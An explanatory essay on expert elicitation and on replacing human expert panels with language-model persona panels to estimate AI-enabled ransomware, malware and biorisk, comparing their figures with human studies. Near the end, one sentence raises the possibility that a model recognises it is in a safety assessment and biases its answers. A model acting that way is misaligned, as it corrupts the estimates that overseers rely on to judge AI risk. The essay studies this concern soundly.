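When there are no past cases to learn from, as with the insurer's new kind of attack, people usually rely on the judgment of specialists instead. *Expert elicitation* means collecting their estimates by a fixed procedure. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both figures are estimates of latent quantities.

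### How an expert panel works

The standard procedure is the *Delphi method*, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts receive the same briefing, and each writes an estimate and reasons for it without seeing the others' answers. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. After two or three rounds, the facilitator combines the final estimates, often as a mean or median.

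A modified version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), lets the experts talk to each other between two rounds of estimates. They should clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

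*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports claims only about expert consensus. Roger Cooke's *classical model* first tests the experts on "seed" questions whose answers only the analyst knows. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the questions nobody can check. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes two long-standing criticisms of the model, that its calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses.

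Expert panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI, an organisation that builds risk models for AI, had people estimate one ransomware scenario. According to its account of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. It had to approach 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part.

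### Models in the experts' seats

Lorenz and Fritz give every role in a Delphi study to a language model. For the insurer, five copies of a model would each receive a *persona*, a short description of an invented expert such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. All five would read the same description of the attacker, the target and the evidence, and each would return an estimate with its reasons. Another copy would summarise the spread of estimates and the main arguments without recommending a value. The first five copies would then revise their estimates, and a program would take the mean, or the median if a few very large estimates would distort the mean.

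SaferAI uses a shorter procedure. The model first considers how an AI that can solve a given hacking task could help an attacker. It then gives an estimate, checks it for over- or underconfidence, and revises it if necessary. A program averages the answers of five personas. The personas do not discuss their answers, because a second round made little difference in early tests.

Replacing an expert panel with language models saves a great deal of time and money. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with model panels, the repeat cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and each run took about eleven minutes.

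### The argument for trusting a model panel

Lorenz and Fritz's argument that these cheap numbers are worth having runs as follows:

1. Nobody can observe the quantity, so nobody can score the estimate directly.
2. A reliable estimator would be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that people can check.
3. A reliable estimator would also respond to evidence. Relevant information should move its estimates in the right direction, and without that information they should fall back towards an uninformed guess.
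4. An estimator that fails either test is therefore unreliable.
5. Agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons add support. Disagreement does not disqualify an estimator, because experts can be wrong.
6. The model panels pass both tests and mostly agree with experts, so they are good enough to supply numbers for a risk model.

The tests in the second and third steps can rule an estimator out, but they can't prove that it is reliable. By Bayes' rule, how much a pass raises the probability of reliability depends on how often an unreliable estimator would also pass. Suppose the insurer starts at a probability of 50% and a reliable estimator always passes. A pass then raises the probability to 91% if one in ten unreliable estimators would also pass, but only to 56% if eight in ten would. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can give final proof.

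### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Only the hidden benchmark scores described earlier could be checked, and the two frontier models estimated them to within about 5 points on average. A model could estimate these scores well and still be poor at estimating real attacks.

The prompt contained the scores of other AI agents on the same benchmark, but the insurer has nothing comparable for a new kind of attack. The models made much larger errors when they saw no other agents' scores. Those errors may be a better guide to how a panel does without reference cases, although the prompt then also lacked the descriptions of the agents.

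The other, more serious reason is that estimating a real risk requires someone to decide what a benchmark score means for actual crime, and the test doesn't. Its evidence and answers are both benchmark scores, so a model could predict the scores perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much the abilities they measure help a criminal.

A controlled trial of people using AI would be a closer proxy, and human experts have already mispredicted the results of one such trial. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The work involved three core tasks used in reconstructing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people predicted before the results came in. The table gives the share of novices who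 completed all three tasks and the median forecast of each group of forecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

The 5.2% amounts to about four people, but chance can't plausibly explain a result so far below 27%. The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain because the groups were small. If a model panel had matched the virologists, it would have scored well on agreement with experts, but its estimate would have been 35 points too high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking parts of a risk model against trials like this one. Researchers could test a model panel in the same way by recording its predictions before the next trial's results are released.

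### Two human panels that disagreed

Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with three human studies. In the smallest, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated how likely a criminal group is to create working malware for an attack on a large company with help from an AI. The researchers told them that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts also saw the hardest task the AI could solve on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and they made a separate estimate for each of five tasks of increasing difficulty.

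The experts worked in two separate groups during a two-hour online workshop, with fifteen minutes for each task. Seven experts finished, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the final estimates for four of the tasks from the five experts whose answers appear for all four.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
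|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Group A argued that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. They disagreed about the step that the benchmark test leaves out.

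Discussion within each group made its members look more certain. On the fourth task, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. On the easiest task, one member of Group B changed their estimate from 75% to 30%. Some of these changes may have corrected misunderstandings, but the groups also moved towards different answers although both had the same material.

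Lorenz and Fritz gave the same five questions to model panels. The table shows the average gap between pairs of panels.

| Panels compared | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Human Group A and human Group B | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and human Group A | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human Group A | 12.8 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's than the two human groups' estimates were to each other. This is easy to achieve because the human groups were far apart. The first two rows also imply that GPT-5.1's estimates were at least 11.6 points from Group B's on average. They were closer to one side of the dispute, and nobody knows which side is right. Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates than Group A, so its estimates were even further from Group B's.

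Some agreement is also easy to achieve. On the easiest task, a program that repeated the supplied 25% would have been within 4 points of both groups' averages. Across their three comparisons, Lorenz and Fritz found that models and people agreed most on questions close to a known baseline and agreed less as the questions moved away from it.

### Attackers, attempts and ransoms

The second human study supplied numbers for a full model of ransomware attacks on small companies. The model, from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Nine experts estimated how these numbers would change for increasingly capable AIs.

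Lorenz and Fritz's panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

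Opus 4.1's estimates imply 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1's. Even if the probabilities agreed, the estimated damage would still differ by those factors.

The written reasons don't explain why. Both model panels mentioned the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, but gave very different numbers. Lorenz and Fritz also used a newer model to label 1,862 explanations from people and models by the kinds of reasoning they contained. After accounting for the panel and the question, these labels explained only about another 2% of the variation in the estimates. Sensible reasons are therefore weak evidence for a particular number.

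In one case, though, the model's reasoning did explain a large gap. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the amount lost by victims who pay, and the human experts started from $550,000. But the question was worded as the average over all successful attacks, so four of the five personas in each model panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000.

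Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask explicitly about victims who pay. The table gives the median first-round estimates in thousands of dollars.

| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, new wording | 575 | 1,000 |

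The new wording removed nearly all of the gap between GPT-5.1 and the experts. With it, Opus 4.1's estimates started in the right place but still rose more steeply than the experts'. The models' original starting point was wrong for the study's purpose, but it came from what was arguably the more literal reading of the question. A gap between models and experts can therefore come from a badly written question.

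Discussion made this error worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing the panel's average of $254,000, it described its answer as an outlier and lowered it to $275,000. The multiplication appeared only in the reasoning that the model produced before the panel's written explanations, so an analyst who read just the explanations could have missed the cause of the error.

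### Lower estimates and narrower ranges

SaferAI's own model panel, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, made a different error on the same ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the estimates together. If three factors are each half the human figure, their product is an eighth of the product of the human figures. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model panel's did, in places more than ten times as large.

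Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts than the same experts, so it would be wrong to conclude that models generally underestimate risk. In the malware dispute, model estimates also seem to vary in which group of experts they are closer to. SaferAI had earlier found its model's estimates consistent with those of the more conservative human experts, while GPT-5.1's were close to those of the less conservative group. The studies used different procedures as well as different models, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

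The Sonnet 4.5 panel also showed less spread than the human panel. The experts became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such an AI in use. The model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges can lower an estimate of average damage even when the best guess goes up. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution with mean

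$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $100,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1 million. The mean is about $242,000. If a model raises the most likely value to $110,000 but gives a range of only $80,000 to $160,000, the mean falls to $113,000. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps to explain why their model panel estimated that AI of late 2025 would reduce the total risk in two of nine scenarios. The model's explanations also said that current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down.

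The panel's estimates of risk didn't always rise with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could solve. This is incoherent because, according to the prompt, the more capable AI could do everything the less capable one could, so it should never be less useful to an attacker. The model's estimates may have depended on how relevant each task looked, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly.

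The human estimates rose steadily, but that may not reflect better judgment. The experts saw all the tasks together, which could have encouraged them to give rising numbers. Some participants in the earlier malware workshop said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task. Lorenz and Fritz's personas also had access to their earlier answers, so the same tendency could have helped produce a steady rise in their estimates.

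### Ice sheets and distant years

The third comparison is about sea level rather than cybersecurity. In 2019 Bamber and colleagues published 22 specialists' estimates of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under weaker and stronger warming. These results may have been in the language models' training data, so agreement between the models and the specialists would be weaker evidence here than in the two newer studies.

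The relative gap between the models' medians and the human medians was already large for 2050, although Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models followed the human medians for the nearer years and diverged for the distant ones. Under stronger warming, both models' medians for 2050 were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300 under stronger warming, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The two models' close agreement on 2050 therefore did not mean that they matched the experts or would agree about later years.

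Lorenz and Fritz also used the ice sheets to test how the panel responds to new evidence. They reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements from after 2018, which showed almost no departure from the earlier trend. The medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the one for 2300 under stronger warming went from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The estimates moved in a sensible direction, but a panel could do that and still react far too strongly or too weakly. A few years of measurements provide little evidence about the next three centuries, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

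### Why agreement among personas is weak evidence

When five experts separately reach the same number, their agreement is some evidence for it, but agreement among five personas is much weaker evidence because they share one model and its training. In the ransomware comparison, Lorenz and Fritz changed only the persona or only the model and measured how much the answers differed in each case.

| What changed | Difference before discussion | Difference after discussion |
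|---|---|---|
| Persona, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model, same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After discussion, the personas of one model looked almost unanimous, but the other model's panel was still more than 4 points away. The personas in each panel had discussed the question only with other personas of the same model. An analyst who used one model and took the final spread of its personas' estimates as a measure of uncertainty would have been far too confident.

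Averaging more personas doesn't remove an error that they all share. If the shared error is 4 points and each persona's independent error is 2 points, the typical error is 4.5 points for one persona, 4.1 for the average of five and 4.0 for the average of a hundred. Using several base models can reduce the shared error, but not any part of it that all the models have in common.

The content of the personas also mattered little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the average estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of estimates in the first round and the disagreement between base models. The personas' stated ranges are not a safe substitute, because on benchmark questions with known answers they contained the true value between 39%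 and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

### Reservations and uses

Jackson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. Some participants doubted whether simulated experts were valid at all, given how little anyone has tested them against known results. The paper also raises a problem of circularity, because a language model would be estimating how dangerous language models are. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as a human expert's.

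The participants still wanted to see the method tested, because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology or cybersecurity, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining model estimates with human oversight. Several of them work at SaferAI, which has an interest in the method. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes one such combination, in which an AI helps draw the evidence together and a small panel of senior experts interprets it.

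A model panel may be most useful before a human panel meets, when it can help even if its numbers are wrong. The ransom question shows that a few dollars' worth of runs can expose an ambiguous worksheet. In the malware workshop, nobody confirmed until afterward that two experts had misread the question. Running models is also an inexpensive way to find which assumptions change the answer, so that the experts can spend their time on those.

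Easily obtained estimates are less useful if they are hard to combine. A reader commenting on SaferAI's account argued that multiplying many narrow estimates leaves out effects that could change the total, such as criminals rushing into a profitable type of attack or defenders spending more after heavy losses. Experts asked directly about total damage might consider these effects. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where people disagree, but conceded that it hadn't tested which approach is more accurate. It also hasn't yet compared its risk models with real incidents.

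These studies are also hard for an insurer to use when nobody has tried the attack before. They estimate how much AI would change a known level of risk, but for an untried attack the numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Murray and colleagues treat choosing realistic starting values for such an attack as a separate problem, which their method does not solve.
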